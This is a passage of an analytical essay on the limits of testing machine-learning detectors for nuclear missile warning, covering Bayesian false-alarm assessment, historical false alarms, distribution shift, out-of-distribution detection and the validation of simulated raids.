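Testers usually have some opinion of a detector before they test it, because they may know how the developers built it and how similar ones have performed. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with test results. The usual Bayesian method requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test begins. Few people could defend a complete prior, and someone could get almost any answer by choosing a convenient one.

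Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of assessors. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, they state only the beliefs that their evidence supports, then find which prior consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest confidence after the test. If the stated beliefs are sound, the right prior cannot give lower confidence than that.

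Here is a simple version. Suppose the assessors believe, with probability $\theta$, that the detector will never raise a false alarm in the conditions of use. They claim nothing about how bad it might be otherwise. The requirement is a rate of no more than $b$ a year. The worst case puts all the remaining probability just above $b$, because a detector that narrowly misses the requirement is the unsuitable one most likely to stay quiet during the test. After $T$ quiet years, the lowest possible confidence that the detector meets the requirement is

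$$C = \frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)e^{-bT}}.$$

For a requirement of one false alarm a century, the formula gives these results:

| Belief beforehand that it never raises a false alarm | Confidence after 30 quiet years | Quiet years needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 294 |
| 80% | 84% | 156 |
| 90% | 92% | 75 |
| 94% | 95% | 19 |

The method is most useful to people who were already nearly convinced that the detector is much better than required. If they believe only that it probably meets the requirement, the worst case puts the good detectors exactly at the limit and the bad ones just above it. Both are then equally likely to finish the test without a false alarm, so such a result adds no evidence that the detector meets the requirement, however long the test runs.

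Confidence of 90 per cent beforehand needs some justification, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists experience with previous similar systems as one source. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes give about 92 per cent, but no country has built ten learned warning detectors and watched each for long enough to know that it succeeded. A mathematical proof can support a strong belief about a small program, but only relative to a formal description of its surroundings, and nobody has a complete description of everything that can look like a missile from orbit.

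Another problem is that test results can be correlated. Two consecutive days at a warning station share the same sensors, season and satellite positions, so the second day provides less evidence than an independent trial would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, when the prior evidence is weak, further successes can lower a conservative assessor's confidence. This can happen because, if each result tends to repeat the one before, a slightly substandard system can produce a very long run of successes, perhaps more easily than a good system whose results are independent.

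Assessors need far fewer quiet years to defend using the detector for another year than to defend a claim about the century. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure over a future period. For the assessors who began at 50 per cent and then saw 30 quiet years, the same worst-case reasoning gives at least a 99.1 per cent chance of no false alarm in the coming year and at least a 92 per cent chance of none in the coming decade.

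Researchers on self-driving cars have proposed a similar method, in which operators deploy the cars in stages and extend the claim as safe mileage accumulates. Others have applied the method to software updates, counting evidence from the old version toward the new one if there is good reason to assume that the update was an improvement. Both ideas could work for a detector's false alarms, though the second would require more than the developers' assurance that retraining had helped.

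### Four false alarms

Even if testing could bound the detector's own error rate, it would not bound the rate of false alarms from the whole network, because they can start almost anywhere in the chain from sensor to president.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official. In his account, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems had reported no launches.

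The missiles came from test data simulating an attack, which had somehow reached the live displays. NORAD was developing software on the same computers that produced live warnings. It had recommended a separate test computer before the incident but did not get the funds. Afterwards the Air Force spent $16 million on an off-site test facility. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls that version a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault.

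The false alerts of June 1980 began in a part of the warning network that carried messages rather than detecting missiles. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2.26 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

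Officers at the command posts realized within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and they differed between command posts. Testers had not covered the last step before transmission. According to GAO, the software made too few checks on outgoing warnings, and Hart and Goldwater add that NORAD had no way to see what it was sending. NORAD later installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines.

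The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed on 26 September 1983 began with a detection error. By the usual account, sunlight reflected off high cloud in line with a Soviet satellite's view of American missile fields, and the software classified the glare as rocket exhaust. The satellite system had entered service only the year before, so its testers had had little time to encounter unusual alignments of sun, cloud and orbit. Petrov doubted that a real attack would be so small, and ground radars never confirmed the alarm.

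On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets from the site, and its early path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The alert reached President Yeltsin, though accounts differ on how seriously he and his advisers took it. Within minutes the radar track showed the rocket heading away from Russia. The radar had correctly reported a rocket, so better detection would not have helped. Apparently nobody had tested whether a launch notice would get from the foreign ministry to the radar crews.

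A tester who examined only the detection software could have expected to find just one of these four, the fault of 1983. Even correct parts may disagree once engineers connect them. Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD and the other command centres still processed data differently, so identical inputs could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980 and resolved about half of the differences. Bowsher also said that false events had not stopped.

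### How likely an alarm is to be true

Suppose that testers did somehow establish a rate of one false alarm a century. An officer who saw an alarm would still need to know how likely it was to be real, and that depends on how often attacks happen. Nobody knows the true figure. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and the detector reports 99 per cent of attacks, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) \approx \frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{0.001 \times 0.99 + 0.01} \approx 9\%.$$

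About ten alarms in eleven would be false, even from a detector that nobody could verify in less than three centuries.

| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real | Quiet years needed to show the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| One a decade | 1% | 30 |
| One a century | 9% | 300 |
| One in 1,000 years | 50% | 3,000 |
| One in 10,000 years | 91% | 30,000 |

Detecting more attacks would barely change these figures. If the detector reported every attack instead of 99 per cent of them, about 9 per cent of alarms from the version with one false alarm a century would still be real.

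Intelligence about a crisis can greatly change the probability that an alarm is real, even if the detector and the message on the screen stay the same. In an ordinary week, the assumed chance of attack is about 1 in 52,000. Suppose that troop movements and intercepted messages persuade analysts that it is 1 in 1,000 for the coming week. An alarm from the detector that gives one false alarm a century would then have about an 84 per cent chance of being real.

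That calculation assumes that the crisis does not affect the detector. If exercises and jamming make false alarms ten times as likely that week, the probability falls to about 34 per cent. Analysts must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If they raised their estimate because of an earlier, doubtful reading from the same satellites, the new alarm partly repeats the old one.

In 1979, relations with Moscow were calm enough that some people doubted the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that officials might have been jumpier in a period of serious tension. In principle, they would have been right to take the alarm more seriously then, even though it would still have been false.

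### What a second sensor adds

Checking satellites against radars, as the American network does, can screen out many false alarms. If officers treat a warning as an attack only when both sensors report one, the rate of false alarms is

$$r_{\text{both}} = r_{\text{satellite}} \times P(\text{radar reports an attack} \mid \text{satellite false alarm}).$$

If the satellites raise one false alarm a decade and each sensor independently detects 99 per cent of real attacks, the radar's value depends on the last term.

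| Chance that the radar repeats a satellite false alarm | False alarms from both together | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | One in 10,000 years | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | One in 1,000 years | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | One a century | 9% |
| Certain | One a decade | 1% |

Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing slightly more attacks, about 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent under these assumptions.

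Multiplying two small error rates is valid only if the errors are independent, and testing can hardly establish that. To show that the radar repeats fewer than 1 in 100 satellite false alarms, a tester would need to observe about 300 satellite false alarms with no repeat by the radar, which would take 3,000 years. The minor alerts handled in display conferences are common enough to study, but independence among minor errors does not guarantee independence among serious ones. In a comparable software example from Butler and Finelli, two programs fail together once in ten million hours, so a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who concluded from this that the programs were independent could overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

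John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so one program's failure makes another's more likely. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that using different versions can still be expected to give some improvement over a single version, but testers cannot assume that the gain is as large as multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

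A satellite and a radar are more plausibly independent than two programs, because they respond to different physical effects. Using both protects against errors about whether a launch has occurred, but gives little protection in a case like 1995, when there really was a rocket. Both could have detected it correctly without showing whether it was an attack.

The cross-check also fails if the mistake enters after the two sets of data are combined. A learned model that combines satellite and radar readings could report an attack that neither sensor shows, and an officer who saw only its output would have nothing to compare it with. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command had a direct feed from the satellites and from the radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, as well as the processed version from NORAD. Its duty officers had orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of a missile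 attack, but after that month's false alerts, they had to compare the direct feed with NORAD's version first under most conditions. Anyone who installs a learned model at that point in the network should keep the direct feed.

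## Can a trained detector be shown to recognise an attack it has never seen?

Officers can count a detector's false alarms, though a useful count could take centuries. Its recall, the share of real attacks it detects, is undefined until an attack happens. To estimate how many attacks it would miss, officers have to measure its performance on proxy events, such as missile tests, and argue that the result would also hold for a real attack.

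Suppose testers run a detector on recordings of 300 missile tests that its developers have never seen, and it reports a launch every time. Its recall is 100 per cent, but only on missile tests, and the result covers only some of the five judgements. A missile test is a positive example of a launch but a negative example of an attack, so a detector that reported an attack each time would have raised 300 false alarms.

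### From missile tests to an attack

Let $P$ be the distribution of sensor readings that launches produce in tests, and $Q$ the distribution they would produce in an attack. Let $M$ be the set of readings on which the detector fails to report a launch. Then

$$Q(M) \le P(M) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_B |P(B) - Q(B)|.$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of readings. It is 0 if tests and attacks produce the same readings equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same readings. The inequality holds because $M$ is a set of readings, so its probabilities under $P$ and $Q$ cannot differ by more than this distance.

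If the detector misses none of 300 independent launches, $P(M)$ is at most about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, by the same $3/n$ rule that applies to false alarms. The guarantee for an attack then depends on the distance.

| Distance between tests and attack | Guaranteed recall after 300 launches without a miss | Guaranteed recall after 30,000 launches without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99.99% |
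| 0.05 | 94% | 94.99% |
| 0.20 | 79% | 79.99% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A hundred times as many launches would add less than one percentage point to any of these guarantees. The distance matters far more, and nobody can estimate it without readings from an attack. Even samples from both distributions might not be enough. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) note in *A theory of learning from different domains* that finite samples do not allow an accurate estimate of this kind of distance for arbitrary distributions.

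A tester can sometimes work out the distance between the tests and an attack by reasoning. If an attack would put more than 100 missiles in the air within minutes, and no test has ever done so, then the probability of more than 100 plumes at once is near 1 in the attack and 0 in the tests. The distance is then about 1, so the guaranteed recall is zero.

A detector could still work when the total variation distance between the test data and the attack data is large, because the distance counts every difference, including those that don't affect the detector. If all the tests took place in summer and the attack came in January, the date stamps alone would put the distance at 1, but a detector that ignored the date would not be affected by that difference.

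Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only the differences that could affect a given type of model. They call the setting with plenty of labelled data the source and the setting where the model will be used the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound for a model $h$ is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates in the source and the target. The divergence $d$ reflects how much the rate of disagreement between two models of that type can change from one setting to the other. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of that type could achieve.

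One of their examples is a spam filter that developers trained on one group's email and want to adapt for a new user. The developers can estimate $d$ from the new user's unlabelled email by training a classifier to tell it from the old email. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. They cannot observe $\lambda$ without labels from the new user, so they assume it is small because people mostly agree about what is spam.

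The developers of a warning detector have no readings from an attack, labelled or unlabelled, so they can estimate neither $d$ nor $\lambda$. Assuming that $\lambda$ is small means assuming that some model of the chosen type would work both in tests and in an attack, which is a large part of what the tester wanted to find out.

The bound is also too loose to give useful figures. Its sampling term depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of model is. That term alone is about 57 percentage points for a very simple type of model with a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 unlabelled examples from each setting. It would be larger for neural networks with the same number of examples, because they are much more flexible. The bound is still useful because it lists the assumptions that someone would have to defend before claiming that a test result carries over.

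### Equal scores, different behaviour

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Nobody can measure the shift from missile tests to an attack, so the next best evidence comes from fields where researchers could collect the unfamiliar data and test models on it.

Researchers have often found that a good test score does not establish how a model will behave on data unlike any it was trained on. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the model's starting values. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions,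 they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

The average fell because of ordinary distribution shift. The scores spread more widely because of what the researchers call underspecification. Training could have produced many models that did equally well on the usual test, and chance decided which one it produced. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. A larger classifier, trained on far more images, did better on average, but its copies' scores still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

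Testers could use the same method on a warning detector by having the developers retrain it ten times with different random seeds, then running all ten versions on simulated raids. If the versions disagreed, the training data would not have determined how the detector responds to a raid, even if every version scored well on missile tests. Agreement would prove much less, as in differential testing.

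All ten might, for example, have learned the same shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected were cancerous. The marks were good evidence of cancer, but they would be missing if the model were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

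Shortcuts can also vary between models with nearly the same score. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences were. All matched human ratings closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version linked occupations with men or women, and compared the result with the share of women working in each occupation. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

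A model trained on recordings of missile tests could learn many shortcuts. If most of the recordings come from a few test ranges, it could learn to recognise the ranges instead of the launches. It would then detect every launch in a test set from the same ranges, but might miss one from a submarine in the middle of an ocean. Testers can check only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. They can do this by changing one feature at a time, for example by pasting a recorded plume onto a different background, and seeing whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't.

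A detector that was merely uncertain about an attack might still be useful, because an officer could look into it. But its stated confidence may be wrong as well. Many classifiers turn their internal scores into probabilities that must add up to 100 per cent across the categories they know. If a model knows only "launch" and "fire" and scores an input at 2 and 8, the standard formula gives

$$P(\text{fire}) = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{2}} \approx 99.8\%.$$

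The result means that the input resembles a fire much more than a launch in the features the model has learned. It is not evidence that the input is a fire or a launch.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions on photographs from four types of camera, then tested them on a fifth type. They compared the calibration of two versions, meaning how well stated probabilities matched actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a group an 80 per cent chance of disease, about 80 per cent of the group have it. The two versions were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the fifth, so someone who had tested them only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either version.

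In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) built a large benchmark to compare methods of estimating uncertainty when the data shift. D'Amour and colleagues say that averaging the answers of several retrained models can reduce false confidence. Averaging is a sensible precaution for a warning detector, but nobody could check how well calibrated the average would be in an attack.

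The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that several features of AI models make it harder for testers and executives to generalise from particular tests. These include the models' sensitivity to small changes in input and their complex dependence on training data.

### Flagging the unfamiliar instead

A detector could alert an officer whenever its input was unlike anything in its training data, so it might not have to recognise an attack. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A related method, anomaly detection, looks for readings very different from the rest. Both are attractive for nuclear warning because a developer can train them entirely on peacetime data, which is plentiful.

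Most methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure something other than unfamiliarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined methods that start from an ordinary classifier. Some of these treat an input as unfamiliar if the classifier has low confidence in every label. But confidence may be low for a blurred photograph of a cat even if the classifier was trained on thousands of cats, and a classifier for cars and trucks may label a dog as a truck with high confidence.

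Other methods compare the classifier's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, with those from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a standard method of this kind to try to pick out pictures of dogs. Given a random dog picture and a random picture of a familiar class, the method rated the dog as stranger 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that would separate them.

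They then checked whether a more sophisticated method could do better with the same features. Using four larger image classifiers, they trained a separate program on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real method would have no unfamiliar examples to train on. Even then, the program could not cleanly separate the difficult cases. Keeping only the most useful features improved the standard method by more than ten percentage points on average, but the features that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images worked less well for others. A developer without attack data would not know which features to keep.

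Li and colleagues report that larger models, more data, ensembles and training on other unfamiliar images did not solve the problem either. The same problem could affect a warning detector. A classifier that learned to separate plumes from fires may represent a raid as many ordinary plumes, and a method that examined each plume by itself would not flag anything unusual.

A better method may be possible, and theorists have tried to establish when. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in several settings, no algorithm that sees only familiar data can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error as the data grow. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), explains that overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is one obstacle, and that the goal remains impossible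 in some cases without overlap.

In 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked at first like a submarine's missile. If a research rocket and an attack can produce the same readings, the right response depends on how often each one produces them. Peacetime data contain only the rockets, so collecting more of the same data would not show how often an attack produces those readings.

The 2024 paper also shows that detection is learnable for images if the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. But it advises against expecting any one algorithm to work everywhere.

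Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is not enough, but prove that detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar data always lie more than some known distance $\tau$ from familiar data. Their detector accepts any reading within $\tau$ of one in the training data and flags everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar reading, because the assumption rules out any that close. At first it also flags many harmless readings, but it flags fewer as the training data cover more of the familiar range.

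Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results when the familiar or unfamiliar data follow a suitably smooth distribution. In general, however, nobody can calculate in advance how much data will be enough. To calculate that, they also need a limit on how widely the familiar data can spread.

When the gap is known, the guarantee against missed attacks comes from the assumption about $\tau$, so the tester has to ask whether an attack would look that different. A raid by hundreds of intercontinental missiles probably would, but a few lines of ordinary code that counted simultaneous tracks could also flag it, if the sensors were working and kept the tracks separate. An attack by one or two missiles, perhaps to destroy a command post before the main raid, might look like a test launch or a research rocket for several minutes. The method is therefore most dependable for large raids, which officers are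 unlikely to overlook.

An officer must still work out what caused a flag, because new rockets, sensor faults and odd weather are unfamiliar too. If a method flagged 1 per cent of the 1,622 events that led to missile display conferences in 1979, officers would have had about 16 extra alerts that year. That seems tolerable for a prompt to check the direct sensor feeds. The flags would still not justify giving the detector a recall figure, because nobody knows what share of attacks the method would flag or what share the detector would recognise.

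### The same gap in a nuclear reactor

Engineers who defend nuclear reactors against hackers have a similar shortage of examples. One danger is false data injection, in which an intruder replaces real sensor readings with fake ones so that operators misjudge what the reactor is doing. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, write that realistic data on such attacks are very hard to collect because the attacks are rare and can take many forms. They say this makes it impossible to validate how well detection methods perform, especially what share of attacks they miss.

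Researchers built a detector for a small research reactor at Purdue University and trained it only on data from normal operation. A neural network predicts the neutron count five seconds ahead, and the system raises an alarm if the average gap between prediction and reading over the last five or 60 seconds is too large. They tested it by inserting readings from real shutdowns into recordings of the reactor at high power, to imitate an intruder trying to make operators think the reactor had stopped. In the most elaborate version, they falsified five signals at once.

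The detector raised false alarms on less than 1 per cent of the normal data. On the staged attacks, its accuracy was about 93 per cent and its recall about 81 per cent. All of those attacks imitated a shutdown, and the researchers assumed that the intruder knew nothing about the detector. The recall figure is a fair measure of how well the detector caught these imitations, but an intruder who made the readings drift slowly might evade it more or less often. The researchers leave that kind of attack to future work.

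The recall figure also depends on what they counted. Each data point covered one second, so 81 per cent is the share of falsified seconds that the detector caught. It caught every fake shutdown once the false power reading began to fall, and apparently most of the missed seconds came before that. If they had counted attacks instead, recall would have been 100 per cent. Similarly, if a warning detector tracked 160 of the 200 missiles in a simulated raid, a vendor could report recall of 80 per cent per missile or 100 per cent per raid.

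The reactor engineers had two advantages over anyone testing a warning detector. They could stage a plausible attack using recordings from the actual plant, and they had a reason to expect harmful attacks to look unusual. Dahm and colleagues point out that a fake reading very close to the true one would be hard to detect but would also do no harm. If the detector is sensitive enough, every harmful attack differs enough from normal to be detected, which resembles the gap that Garov and Chaudhuri require. Nuclear warning has no such link, because a single missile on an ordinary-looking path could destroy a city.

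### How much follows from shared physics

A rocket engineer might reasonably be more optimistic. Burning fuel gives off infrared radiation in the same way on a test range as in a war, and a warhead falls under the same gravity. An attack may be politically unprecedented, but a satellite would detect plumes of a kind it has detected many times before, and the missile may be the same model as one flown in a test last year.

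This argument has real force, and it is possible to put it in mathematical form. Suppose that no kind of reading is more than $w$ times as common in an attack as in the tests. Then

$$Q(M) \le w\,P(M).$$

If 300 test launches without a miss put $P(M)$ at 1 per cent or less, and no kind of reading would be more than three times as common in an attack as in the tests, the detector would miss at most 3 per cent of the attack's launches. A tester can estimate $w$ partly from weather records, satellite orbits and the known locations of silos. It would be better still to group the test launches by cloud cover, viewing angle and missile type and look for misses in each group. If there were 20 groups, each with 300 launches and no misses, or 6,000 launches in all, the mix of conditions on the day of the attack would hardly matter.

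The bound fails if an attack produces a kind of reading that never appeared in the tests, because $w$ is then infinite. Tests and attacks share the same physics, which makes such a reading less likely for a single plume but does not rule it out.

The physics of the missile is also different from what a model has learned about it. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this kind of gap with an epidemic. They simulated an outbreak using three standard equations, then fitted the same equations to the early data. Although the equations were exactly right and the fit was excellent, the forecasts varied enormously. Early data show only how fast cases are growing, and many combinations of infectiousness and length of illness produce the same growth.

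For instance, an illness that lasts 20 days with a transmission rate of 0.35 a day grows at first by $0.35 - 1/20 = 0.3$ a day. So does one that lasts a single day with a transmission rate of 1.3. Under the equations, 58 per cent of the population would be ill at the peak of the first epidemic and about 3 per cent at the peak of the second. A forecaster could not tell from the early cases which epidemic to expect. A neural network trained on plumes usually has even less information, because nobody has given it the equations.

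The Q-53 radar is a closer example. Mortar rounds follow the same ballistics whether they fly alone or in a volley, but the radar did much worse on volleys.

How much the argument supports therefore depends on which of the five judgements the detector is making.

Testing is most informative about whether a detector can recognise that a launch has occurred. A missile plume means a launch in both a test and an attack, and the first launch of a surprise attack might appear against an otherwise quiet background, much as a test launch does. If the tests covered the relevant missiles and weather, good recall on them is fair evidence that the detector would notice that first launch. The evidence is weaker for the fiftieth launch, when plumes may overlap in the satellite's view, and weaker still if the enemy has begun to jam or dazzle the sensors.

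How well a detector can be tested on whether a missile threatens defended territory depends a great deal on its design. It would be much better for the model to predict where the missile will land and for ordinary software to check that point against a map. Every launch with a known end point could then test the prediction, wherever the missile came down. If a developer instead trained the model to answer "threat" or "no threat" directly, the recordings would contain almost no real threats, because countries do not aim their test missiles at each other's cities.

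Once a missile's engines have stopped, a conventional program can calculate its ballistic path from gravity and air resistance, so there may be little reason to use a learned model. Shared physics helps less while the engines are burning, because the missile can still change course. It also helps less with a glide vehicle, which manoeuvres on the way down.

It is harder to show that a detector can tell whether launches form a large raid. Each missile obeys familiar physics, but enemy planners choose how many to launch and how closely to space them. If a detector had an even chance of missing each missile in a raid of 200, and the misses were independent, it would almost certainly still count at least 70. But if it merged nearby missiles into one track, or if jamming affected a whole region, it could miss many missiles at once and count far too few. Recordings of single launches would not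 reveal this problem, so testers would need scenes crowded with missiles.

Many missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the plume may look the same with both. If it does, a model given only sensor readings cannot tell whether an attack is nuclear, however much it is tested. It could use the missile type and launch site as clues, but these reflect how a country arms and bases its forces, which the country can change.

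A missile fired by accident burns like one that a president ordered, so a sensor that detects the burn cannot tell whether the launch was deliberate. Ben-David and colleagues include a term in a simpler version of their bound that measures how often the correct answer for the same input differs between source and target. For a lone missile heading towards a city, the correct answer might be "accident" in peacetime and "attack" in a war, so the term could be large even if the sensor readings were identical. To do better, a model would need other information, such as intelligence reports on the enemy's leaders, and its developers would have no examples of such reports from the hours before a nuclear attack.

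## Can simulation supply the missing attack?

Recordings of missile tests mostly show one launch at a time. To test or train a detector on 200 launches, decoys and jamming all at once, testers and developers have to simulate the attack and feed the resulting sensor readings to the detector.

### How to build a raid

A simulated raid starts with intelligence about the enemy's missiles. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019) describes the process at the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops American interceptors and many of their sensors. Intelligence analysts spend months, and sometimes more than a year, assessing a foreign missile's size, its performance and how it looks to a sensor. MDA's engineers then turn the assessment into a threat model, a program that reproduces the missile's flight and appearance.

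The simulator computes each missile's path from Newton's laws:

$$\ddot{\mathbf r} = -\frac{\mu\,\mathbf r}{r^3} + \frac{\mathbf T + \mathbf D}{m}.$$

Here $\mathbf r$ is the missile's position relative to the centre of the Earth, $r$ its distance from the centre, $\mu$ the strength of the Earth's gravity, $\mathbf T$ the thrust, $\mathbf D$ the air resistance and $m$ the mass, which falls as fuel burns. $\mathbf T$ is zero once the engines stop, and $\mathbf D$ is practically zero above the atmosphere.

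Next, the simulator works out what each sensor would receive. The brightness of a plume at an infrared satellite is

$$E = \frac{\tau I}{R^2},$$

where $I$ is the plume's intensity, $R$ its distance from the satellite and $\tau$ the fraction of the radiation that gets through the air. Thick cloud keeps $\tau$ close to zero until the missile climbs above it. The simulator adds the plumes to a background of sunlit cloud, fires and warm ground, then imitates the sensor's noise and blurring. Two plumes inside one picture element become a single spot. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so a warhead twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the energy.

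Finally, the engineers add countermeasures such as decoys and jamming. The result is a stream of sensor readings in which every object has a correct label.

| Part of the simulation | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Speed and plume of types seen in tests | Types not yet flown, wartime modifications |
| Flight paths | Gravity, air resistance, tracks of test flights | The enemy's targets and choice of path |
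| Raid plan | Rough numbers of silos, submarines and launchers | How many missiles the enemy fires, in what order and how fast |
| Background | Years of recordings of cloud, fires and glints | The scene after the first warheads explode |
| Sensors | Noise and resolution in daily use | Behaviour when overloaded, damaged or jammed |
| Countermeasures | Decoys and jammers seen in tests or wars | Anything the enemy has kept secret |

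The United States and the Soviet Union exploded several nuclear weapons at high altitude, the last of them in 1962, and recorded some of the effects on radar and radio. Engineers can use those results, but must calculate what the same explosions would do to a modern infrared satellite.

### Where validation stops

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets out the procedure for deciding whether to trust such a simulation. It lets testers use simulation for scenarios too large or dangerous to create live, which plainly includes a nuclear raid.

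The service's operational test agency first writes an accreditation plan, which sets out how much uncertainty the agency will accept. Verification might then include checking that a simulated warhead above the atmosphere follows the ellipse that theory predicts. For validation, testers compare the simulation with live data from matching conditions. They must not use data that the developers used to build or fit the simulation, so if engineers adjusted a plume model until it matched 50 recorded launches, the testers need data from other launches.

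A raid simulator could get through all this for single missiles of familiar types. The difficulty comes with the raid as a whole, which has no referent, meaning real-world data against which testers can check a simulation. The manual anticipates gaps of this sort and offers several partial remedies:

- Testers can vary the inputs to see which ones matter.
- They can compare the simulation with a more detailed one, or ask experts to review it.
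- They can extrapolate from physical law, provided that they quantify the uncertainty.
- They can divide the simulation into parts and validate each part and every connection between them.

Even with the last remedy, which sounds the most promising, the connections between parts are harder to validate than the parts themselves. The six parts in the table form 15 pairs, and recordings can test some of these, such as how plumes look against cloud. Testing how the enemy's jammers affect the satellites requires those jammers or a good copy. Some problems also appear only when three parts interact. For example, jamming that only blurs the track of a single missile might make 50 neighbouring tracks impossible to separate.

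The Department of Defense manual says that a lack of live data "may prevent the accreditation" of a simulation for some conditions. Officials therefore decide whether to accredit it, and DOT&E can also waive the requirement to accredit a simulation before its official runs. The test agency could reasonably accredit a raid simulator to estimate what the satellites would see if 200 missiles of known types took off at specified times. It would have much less basis for accrediting the simulator to estimate how often a detector would recognise whatever attack an enemy chose.

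The manual requires numerical estimates of uncertainty even when there are no live data, and it accepts Fermi estimates, which are rough but educated guesses. An engineer can make a decent guess about the brightness of a new missile's plume from its fuel and thrust. But putting a number on how quickly the enemy would launch 200 missiles only expresses an opinion about a war plan.

### A mistake shared by training and testing

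Suppose that every raid in a simulator consists of 200 missiles launched over four minutes, because the simulator's designers expect an enemy to fire everything as fast as possible. A detector trained on these raids learns, in effect, to report a large raid when it counts at least 20 launches in a minute. The simulated raids have about 50 launches a minute, so the detector reports 99 per cent of them and misses a few because of cloud and noise. Testers then generate new raids with different weather and targets, and the detector again reports 99 per cent of them.

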